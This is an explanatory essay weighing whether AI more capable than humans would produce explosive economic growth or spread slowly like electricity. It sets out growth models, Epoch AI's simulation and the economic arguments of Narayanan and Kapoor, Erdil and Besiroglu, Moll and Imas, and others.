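# Whether AI more capable than humans would transform the economy or leave economic life looking normal

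## What is being disputed and how it would be measured

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to the economy if AI outperformed the best people at most or all tasks. Some expect output to grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or some other break with the past. Others expect AI to spread much as electricity and computers did, with jobs, incomes and institutions adjusting over decades. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that economists mostly put the effect on growth below 3% a year, while people close to the AI industry put it as high as 30%.

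Both sides can cite evidence from late 2026. In some fields AI has already passed the best humans. After it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, the mathematician Yates (2026) judged in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Yet most people went on working, shopping and paying rent much as before. In November, 170.5 million Americans were working or looking for work, unemployment was 4.0% and hourly pay was 3% higher than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*.

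Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that the muted labour-market data could mean either that AI's economic effects will stay small or that they have barely begun.

### Capability, consequences and timing

People often argue at once about three questions that have to be settled separately: how capable AI will become, what would happen to the economy if it surpassed people, and how soon any of this would come.

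People can expect rapid gains in AI capability without expecting rapid economic growth. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion of capabilities is already under way, yet they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to improve itself by 2028, according to the journalist Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Clark's forecast is about capability, and deriving a growth rate from it would take further argument.

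Thompson also notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US growth was average and unemployment was still under 5%. These figures are evidence about how soon any transformation might come, but only weak evidence about what AI would do once it outperformed people in all areas, because no economy has yet had such AI.

Published probabilities can also combine these questions. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100. This estimate covers capability, consequences and timing together. The estimate would imply a 50% chance of explosive growth given automation if widespread automation by 2100 were certain, but about 71% if automation had only a 70% chance. They also cite a 2021 estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson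 of a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, which isn't directly comparable because it assumes that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

An AI might be "better than the best people" at mental work and still be unable to wire a house. It might not even be good at all mental work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, model only cognitive tasks. They leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

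### The economic terms

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's gross domestic product (GDP) figures, defines GDP in its *Glossary* as the value of the final goods and services produced within a country. Counting only final goods and services avoids counting flour once at the mill and again in the bread. GDP is also the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government purchases and net exports. Building a data centre therefore adds to GDP as investment, whether or not anyone later makes good use of it. A free chatbot answer that saves someone an evening adds almost nothing because, as Korinek and colleagues point out, AI's use in households lies largely outside GDP.

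Growth figures normally refer to *real* GDP, which is adjusted for changes in prices. In the third quarter of 2026, US output rose at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars but 4.3% in real terms, with higher prices accounting for the difference (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). An annual rate of 4.3% means that output grew about 1.1% in three months, a pace that would produce 4.3% growth if it lasted a year. Growth usually doesn't hold steady for that long. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts annual rates of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% by the end of that year. The Bureau also revised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%. A single quarter's growth therefore can't establish or rule out an AI boom.

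Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) divides output by labour and capital combined, so its growth is the part of output growth that neither more work nor more equipment explains. If firms buy more computers for each worker but find no better way of producing things, labour productivity can rise without any gain in TFP. In 2025, US private businesses outside farming produced 2.6% more from 1.7% more combined input, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) puts TFP growth at 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Labour productivity grew 2.2%, and more than half of that growth came from extra capital per hour and a more skilled workforce.

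The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay, with the rest going mainly to owners of capital. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) explains that official statisticians compute it by dividing labour compensation by output in current dollars. By that measure it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Korinek and colleagues use a different measure, which puts the share today at 60%. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but the labour share falls to 45%. Workers as a group would then receive about 59 (1.32 × 45) for every 60 they would have received without AI if the share had stayed at 60%, so labour as a whole would gain nothing even though the economy was about a third larger.

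The last term, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. A hospital with instant diagnosis still needs people to change dressings, and extra diagnoses are a poor substitute for that work. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce task limits output, while above 1, an abundance of one task or input can make up for a scarcity of another.

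Suppose that half of all spending goes on tasks where AI multiplies the amount done by *x*, and that the amount done in the other half does not change. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues assume, the standard formula multiplies total output by

1 ÷ (0.5/*x* + 0.5).

A tenfold improvement then multiplies output by 1.8, a hundredfold improvement multiplies it by 1.98, and no improvement can double it. With an elasticity of 2, the multiplier is (0.5√*x* + 0.5)², so a tenfold improvement multiplies output by 4.3 and a hundredfold one by about 30. The example is deliberately rigid, since in practice some of the people AI displaced would move into the other half and raise its output. But much of the disagreement over growth is about this parameter, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge estimates above and below 1.

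### What a growth rate amounts to

Because growth compounds, small differences in the yearly rate become very large differences in output. At a yearly rate *g*, output after *n* years is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times what it was. Moll and Imas therefore suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into a rate. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, since the fifteenth root of 2 is 1.047. Becoming ten times as rich in the same period requires 16.6% a year.

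| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 |

The US economy has recently grown at around 2% a year, so even the 4.7% row would be a remarkable change. The rates in the table apply only if the faster growth starts immediately. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the following ten for output to double within the same 15 years. At the other end of the table, growth of 16.6% a year for 30 years would make output a hundred times larger.

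Predictions of "doublings" also need a time interval to imply a growth rate. Moll and Imas quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas recommending that people factor "economic doublings" into their expectations for the 2030s, and they take this to mean growth of 100% a year. But the quotation includes no interval, and a single doubling over the decade would require growth of only 7.2% a year.

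Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth more exactly, as a year in which real gross world product, the combined output of all countries, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the previous peak rather than just the year before excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output by a third and output returned to its old level within a year, that year's 50% growth would not count. Growth of 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, doubles output in under three years.

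### What "transformed" and "normal" could each mean

When people say that AI will or won't transform the world, they may be thinking of economic growth, jobs and pay, who holds power, or daily life.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who made "normal" a slogan, use the word for a technology whose effects arrive over decades and under human control, as electricity's did. Those effects can still be very large. To call AI normal "is not to understate its impact", they write in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes. The first question in a set of slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, is how soon AI's "transformative effects" will unfold. Thompson's summary of what they count as normal includes financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to rein in, lost occupations and arms races between attackers and defenders. A stock-market bubble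 or a vanished trade would therefore not by itself contradict their view.

Employment would depart from the normal pattern if displaced workers could not find other work, or found it only at much lower pay. The disappearance of some kinds of work would not be enough, since engines displaced most farm labour and the people found other things to do. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues partly fits this description, with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed by 2030. In that scenario, cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, but wages in all other occupations are 34% higher.

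Power can shift even if measured economic growth barely changes. Thompson describes the view that the first country whose AI can improve itself might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. That advantage could be military or political before it affected anyone's income, and GDP doesn't measure military or political power.

Daily life is even harder to measure. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle points out that printing accounts for 0.5% of British GDP and electricity generation for about 2%, although modern life would be impossible without either. Their shares are small partly because the technologies succeeded and their products became cheap. Paying for an hour of good reading light took three hours of labour in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second by the late twentieth, so people now spend little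 on it. Electricity may still have added a lot to growth while it was spreading, but its small share today shows that a technology can be everywhere in people's lives and barely visible in a breakdown of national output.

So the same person can sensibly answer "normal" on one count and "transformed" on another. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, the critic oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she also thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and she considers that the question that matters.

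### Four positions

Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner take explosive growth seriously. They argue that if AI could replace workers, investment could multiply labour as it multiplies machines. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a normal technology whose economic effects will come as fast as firms and institutions adopt it. Moll and Imas expect growth to rise without exploding and suggest 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

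The remaining position is that the world could change completely while the growth figures look ordinary. The people who lend it support have little else in common. Coyle's examples are technologies that became cheap and indispensable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to the Riemann proof by warning that the same methods might lead to an extinction-level threat, unpredictably and possibly soon (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Such a catastrophe could happen without an economic boom first.

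These positions conflict less than their holders' tone suggests, largely because they cover different time spans. Moll and Imas decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, while Davidson's estimate runs to the end of the century. If growth stayed in single digits until 2040 and became explosive in 2070, neither side would have been wrong.

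## The case for explosive growth

A growing economy can buy more lathes and build more warehouses, but it can't readily add workers at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, describes labour as probably the only key input with this limit.

Today, without extra people to work with the machines, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so investment alone eventually stops raising output, and further growth has to come from better technology. If AI, with robots for the physical work, could do everything that workers do, investment could add AI workers as well as machines. The larger workforce would produce more, and part of the extra output would buy more AI workers. Economists call such an input accumulable, unlike human labour, because a country can't create more people by investing its output.

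### How quickly machines would pay for themselves

This loop would keep an economy growing without human workers, but it need not grow fast. Take an economy in which capital does every task, physical ones included. Let *A* be the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, *s* the share of output that people save and invest, and *d* the share of capital that wears out. Capital grows by what people invest minus what wears out, and output grows with it:

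growth = *sA* − *d*.

Suppose that machines have replaced every worker, people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and capital produces a third of its value annually, about what it does in rich countries now. Then $100 of machines makes $33 of output a year. About $8.30 of that goes into new machines while $5 of old machines wear out, so the capital stock and output both grow by 3.3%, roughly as fast as today's world economy. Even if people saved everything and consumed nothing, growth would reach only 28%.

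If capital produced its own value in a year (*A* = 1), the economy would grow by 20% a year. For growth of 30%, *A* would have to be 1.4, so machines would have to produce their own value in under nine months. Replacing labour would therefore lead to explosive growth only if machines produced their own value very quickly or kept getting better. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret *A* as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising, so does the growth rate. If *A* started at a third and rose by 10% a year, growth would reach 30% after about 15 years. If it rose by 2% a year, this would take more than 70 years.

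Erdil and Besiroglu examine whether AI workers could earn back their cost fast enough for explosive growth. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, they calculate, an AI worker with the same computing power would cost about $15,000. In a standard growth model with no technological progress, growth then exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its output. This implies an *A* of about 1.5 in the formula above, because they treat wear and tear as negligible. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to save 40%, which some East Asian countries have done.

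This result depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. With a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁶ operations a second, each worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so waiting a decade would cut the cost to a sixteenth. They leave out the cost of robot bodies.

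The calculation also assumes that AI workers can produce with very little equipment. Growth in the model is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers, which would leave each $15,000 worker with about $6,400 of buildings, vehicles and machinery. An American worker today has about $424,000 worth, by the paper's figures for the US capital stock and labour force. The result therefore depends on AI workers substituting for physical equipment to an extent far outside the data the model draws on.

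### Ideas that grow with the workforce

The simple formula leaves out research. A second factory needs its own machines, but it can use the same knowledge as the first. If doubling people and machines doubles output when knowledge stays the same, then doubling researchers as well should more than double it. Economists call this increasing returns.

How much research raises productivity depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure of 0.32 for the United States, taken from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter (2 to the power 0.32 is 1.25). Doubling every input, including research effort, would then multiply output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. If that output paid for more workers and researchers, the next increase would be larger still, and the growth rate would keep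 rising. This is called hyperbolic growth. Taken literally, the equations reach infinite output on a finite date, which is impossible, so some limit missing from them would have to slow growth first.

The feedback works even with some diminishing returns to machines and AI workers. If doubling them raises output by more than about 60% with knowledge unchanged, better ideas make up the shortfall. This partly answers an objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), that growth in such models fades if returns to capital are slightly too low and goes to infinity if they are slightly too high. The objection applies to the simple formula. Including research leaves more room for error, but only if the 0.32 still holds when billions of AI researchers are at work. The Foundation expects that figure to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological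 breakthrough. It also doubts that increasing returns in one industry add up to increasing returns for the whole economy, since people tire of pizza and a better way of making it may not improve hamburger production.

Growth could also pass 30% a year for a while without any lasting feedback, if a lot of automation came at once. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, AI does 90% of tasks in almost unlimited quantity and all human workers move to the remaining 10%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. If the change took 17 years, growth would average 31% a year. They consider this argument less robust than their other two, the growing AI workforce and increasing returns. The supply of AI would not be unlimited, since they estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Economists also disagree about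 how much weak links, the tasks that production can't do without, would hold back the rest of production.

### The long record and the recent one

Growth on this scale would be unprecedented, but growth has sped up before. According to estimates in *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took about 1,000 years to double after the year 0. The next doubling took about 600 years, and later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. But the following doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

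Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The second is that for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because population grew until incomes fell back. Together they imply that population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. It roughly did. Between 1500 and 1900, population rose from 425 million to 1,625 million, and its yearly growth rate rose from 0.25% to 0.83%.

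Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, which cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, and therefore presumably by original population. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of that order would be 1 in 120. The test is ingenious, but it covers only five regions, and the calibrated model predicts a population density for the Americas of about a sixth of the actual figure.

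The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of jumps. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits a model in which output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is heading toward doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar proportions would make output double every one to three weeks. But the same method puts the next jump in 1976 or 1996, and it extrapolates from only two or three past transitions.

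Hanson's figures do not independently confirm Kremer's either. His output series comes from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who built it from population estimates, largely the ones Kremer used, because almost nobody recorded output before modern times. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the long record said that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics might offer no more insight than talking it over. It is hard to doubt that growth accelerated, but the exact shape of the acceleration, which any extrapolation depends on, is much less certain.

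Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For thousands of years, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. From around 1880, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. Growth then became steady, as a growing number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI that could replace people in both production and research would restore the feedback loop, because extra output could be spent on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

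Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers all arrived in that time without noticeably speeding up growth for long. Someone who expects AI to resemble them can point out that each must have looked like a break with the past, and that growth over this period is more recent and far better measured than growth in the Stone Age.

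Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a good rule for most inventions, including cheap fusion power, which they wouldn't expect to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI because it would let investment multiply labour in general, which no earlier technology did. They argue that steady 2% growth is what we should expect while people remain the scarce input.

The Foundation for American Innovation prefers an explanation by the economist Thomas Philippon, in which technology adds roughly the same amount to productivity each year rather than the same percentage. In 130 years of US data, Philippon finds that the size of these additions changed only once, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. A technology like AI could make the yearly additions larger and speed up growth for a time, but the percentage rate would fall again as the economy grew. The Foundation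 thinks growth could speed up dramatically but struggles to imagine it staying at 30% a year for long.

The two records aren't enough to settle the question. The long one shows that growth isn't fixed at 2%, but not that AI workers would have the same effect as more people. For most of that history, growth meant a larger population with about the same standard of living. An economy could add many AI workers without people consuming much more, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth would be considerably harder to reach if AI did little for research.

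Davidson is fairly cautious. A curve fitted to the past 10,000 years reaches infinite output in 2047, which he treats as a reason to keep an open mind, not as a forecast. He gives more weight to the steady record for the near future and to the accelerating one for longer periods. He also thinks stagnation is quite plausible, since slower population growth will mean fewer additional researchers. In the expert survey he found most useful, every respondent saw at least a 90% chance that growth per person would average under 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth figures and hadn't raised the possibility of advanced AI.

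### Nine objections and an even chance

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI able to do most or all human work might still fail to produce explosive growth, and judge how likely each one is to prevent it.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The restrictions would have to hold worldwide for decades, against enormous incentives | Unlikely |
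| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | More than 30–40 years looks implausible, and the last tasks bring the biggest gains | Unlikely |
| AI doesn't reliably do what people want | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too hard | The AI workforce could still grow fast without new ideas | Very unlikely |
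| Official statistics miss the growth | Agencies would adapt, and their past errors show little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| People prefer services from other people | Output could rise about eightfold even if they reserved a quarter of tasks for humans | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit output | Those limits are still a very long way off | Very unlikely |

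The paper is right that the physical limits are remote, but its reply on regulation is weaker. Its main precedent is Britain's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated that attempt, which shows how hard it is for one country to keep a technology from others, but it is weaker evidence on whether hospitals, courts and licensing boards could slow a technology at home.

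In their reply about equipment, Erdil and Besiroglu also pass quickly over the large gap between China's growth and explosive growth. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, and reached about 15% in its best year, while borrowing technology that already existed elsewhere. They argue that twice that peak rate, for the whole world and with AI helping to build the new equipment, is not far enough from experience to justify serious doubt, but others might well disagree.

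Even if each of the nine obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, together they could still be likely to. If "unlikely" means 15% and "very unlikely" 5%, and the obstacles are independent, the chance of escaping all nine is only 36%. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the obstacles to be somewhat correlated, since an intelligence powerful enough to get around one bottleneck would probably find ways around others. That correlation raises the chance of escaping all nine.

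The paper's introduction gives even odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen. Its discussion instead uses "about as likely as not" for the chance of explosive growth *if* AI automates nearly everything. Both estimates can be right only if such automation is almost certain this century, and the paper leaves the argument for that to other work. The conditional estimate fits the analysis better because the nine objections address it. The paper adds that, given AI that can do most or all tasks, any probability of explosive growth under 20% would be unreasonably low.

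### Which assumptions produce which kind of growth

Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. They sort the economic models by what AI automates, which matters more than how intelligent it is.

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Result for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Machines stay as productive as they are | Steady, and fast if machines pay back quickly |
| Production | Machines keep improving | The growth rate keeps rising |
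| Production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Much faster, but steady |
| Research only | Ideas soon become much harder to find | Somewhat faster |
| Research only | Each advance makes further research much more productive | Hyperbolic |
| Production and research | Ideas become harder to find, but resources are not a severe limit | Hyperbolic in most cases |

The row on natural resources shows that growth can depend heavily on the share of income going to owners of land, minerals and the like, which is now less than 5%. If technology improves by 1% a year and machines do all the work, a resource share of 5% gives growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when people still do the work. With a resource share of 20%, the same technology would give only 5%. If production required a scarce resource that nothing could replace, growth would depend on finding ways to use less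 of it, and might eventually slow even with everything automated.

Automating research alone raises long-run growth surprisingly little in the standard version of these models. With much the same estimate of how hard ideas are to find, and a human population growing by 1% a year, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from about 0.33% to 0.5%. There could be a burst of faster progress first, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI research might have stronger feedback than human research. But the robust case for very fast growth depends on automating production, which includes physical work. AI that outdid people only at mental tasks would not be enough for machines to build more machines on their own.

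Their review also argues that as long as machines that can do all human work are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if they get no cheaper. Full automation may therefore arrive without a breakthrough, though this reasoning can't be used to predict when.

Most of these results require capital to become a close substitute for labour. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy where it isn't one at first. Machines and workers may complement each other at any given level of automation, but as the economy accumulates data and capital, it automates more tasks until labour hardly matters. Output becomes infinite in finite time, as in the other hyperbolic models, so this model too can describe the start of an acceleration but not its end.

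In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek report that none of the expected signs of such a transformation had appeared. Capital and labour still complemented each other, and growth was not rising. They add that a transformation starting in research would give little warning in economic data. If so, ordinary growth figures would be weak evidence against the theory until very late.

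### Epoch's simulated economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole loop. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and software. Some of the computing power trains AI, and more of it for training lets AI do more tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. They produce output together with people, equipment and natural resources, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make consumers as well off as possible over time. During automation, the simulated economy grows at 2 to 20 times the recent rate of about 3%.

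In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how early growth accelerates in their model. With the standard settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated between 50% and 70%. They then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how much automation is achievable, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

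The simulation does poorly where it can be checked against events. Its standard run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The largest commitments at the time, such as OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, were around $500 billion, spread over several years. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that investors may know of something the model lacks. The second explanation looks at least as good, because Potlogea and Ho know of several things the model lacks. It assumes that firms adopt AI without delay and that software can replace manual workers without robots. However, it also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would raise growth.

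In the model, moderate bottlenecks don't prevent a large acceleration in growth, provided that computing power can replace people at any task and firms use it as soon as it can. Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub to review the model. He praised its treatment of hardware and software but questioned the idea of accumulating labour, because a firm can switch copies of an AI system on or off at will, and what it builds up is algorithms and specialised equipment. His more serious criticism is that the simulation holds constant the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and with it how much people and AI depend on each other. AI that starts as an assistant may later become a manager or a replacement, and Golub suspects that many of the results would change if the elasticity did.

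## The case that AI is a normal technology

Epoch AI's simulation assumes that firms adopt AI as soon as it can do a task. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that adoption and the reorganisation that follows it are the slowest steps and will spread AI's economic effects over decades.

A delay like that could by itself prevent explosive growth. If AI took five years to double what the economy could produce, it would add about 15 percentage points a year to growth. If the doubling took 30 years, it would add 2.3 points a year. Even a tenfold increase would add only about 6 points a year if it took 40 years. Slow adoption would also slow the loop in which AI's output is reinvested in more AI.

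In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that people should treat it as a tool they can and should control. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. If AI remade the economy in five years, the prediction would be wrong, but people might still be right to insist on control.

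Narayanan and Kapoor regard their prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now and say they don't know what would come after that, so their essay doesn't argue against explosive growth in, say, 2080.

### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies turn the methods into products. People and firms decide to use the products. Finally, their use spreads through the economy, which may require firms, laws and social norms to change. The table draws on Narayanan's slides and uses programming as the example.

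| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation in products | AI code editors | Trials of whether professionals do better with the tool | Unreliability, and the work of fitting AI to each use |
| Adoption by users | People making simple apps | Surveys | Habits, learning and safety |
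| Diffusion through the economy | Software made for one person or team | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

The limits on methods are the weakest part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades, and that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Nineteen months after they wrote this, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. But they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

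Product development is harder to speed up because AI often has to learn from real use, where mistakes have consequences. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed tests in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly the tests could become more realistic. Elsewhere, AI may lack data to learn from because an office hasn't written down how its work is done, or because privacy rules stop a hospital from sharing its records. AI might then have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

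This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmark scores as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law much more than the ability to practise it. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade because there are right answers. Deciding how to argue a case is much harder to grade because good lawyers can disagree, but automating it would change the profession far more. When researchers gave AI tools to professionals in realistic conditions, the tools generally helped, but modestly.

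In January 2026, Narayanan suggested that AI excels at chess because it gets immediate, accurate feedback, and that nothing can give such feedback on millions of legal arguments. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so AI's success in mathematics fits this explanation and is weak evidence about how well AI will do in law. However, the explanation only covers how companies train AI today, and Narayanan accepts that a breakthrough in reasoning could come tomorrow.

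Adoption is slowest where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as reoffend or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to inspect, and their mistakes are harder to catch in advance. When the medical software company Epic tested its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the tool seemed accurate, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for an early warning.

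The sepsis case shows why a hospital would hesitate. The 50 applications are more ambiguous, because agencies may have kept the old statistics for reasons other than safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think some human behaviour is nearly unpredictable, and if so, a newer model would have offered little improvement. Low adoption doesn't prove that safety concerns are holding back something valuable.

### Why the electric factory took 40 years

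Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in 1882, but although electric generators were common, their effect did not appear in the productivity statistics until about 1920. This roughly fits Philippon's finding that the amount added to US productivity each year became larger around 1930.

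In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts, and belts and gears carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. When electricity arrived, owners replaced only the steam engine and gained little. The advantage of electricity was that wires could carry power anywhere, so each machine could have its own motor and stand wherever the work needed it. Factories could then arrange their machines in the order they were used, as a production line.

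Electrifying factories took so long partly because nobody knew at first what an electric factory should look like. Firms in many industries had to experiment. They had to redesign buildings, change how they controlled production, and hire and train people for jobs with more autonomy. Labour laws changed too. Many of these changes brought little benefit until the others were in place, so an owner who tried only one might reasonably have been disappointed by electricity.

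In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) applies this to AI agents. He compares using them as "drop-in replacements" for workers to putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been. He says the reorganisation of work has not really started, even in programming, and expects it to be fundamental "a couple of decades from now". That is about half the time electricity took. The IMF (2025) likewise concludes from the history of steam, electricity and computing that AI will need new kinds of organisation and ways of working.

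### Work as directing and checking AI

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. They prefer to ask how much power an AI has to change the world, which depends on what people let it do. However much an AI knew about medicine, for example, it couldn't do a medical researcher's job unless society let it run large experiments on patients.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, organisations would audit AI systems before using them, limit what the systems could reach, make their actions reversible and have monitoring software call in a person when something looked wrong. They don't expect a person to approve every decision, because either the approvals would become a formality or a less careful competitor would win. Simpler, more reliable AI could monitor more capable AI. People would also spend more time specifying what they want, which Narayanan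 and Kapoor say is already a large part of the work of outsourcing software development.

They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of this kind of work. Factory work has changed in a similar way, with people who once made things by hand now programming robots, monitoring assembly lines and checking quality. The essay also quotes Karen Levy's account of American truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with paperwork and customers. Software that could drive on a motorway would leave most of that work undone. And as automation makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks that are still scarce, including some that don't exist yet.

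The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. In his slides, Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades. He can't name a capability at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

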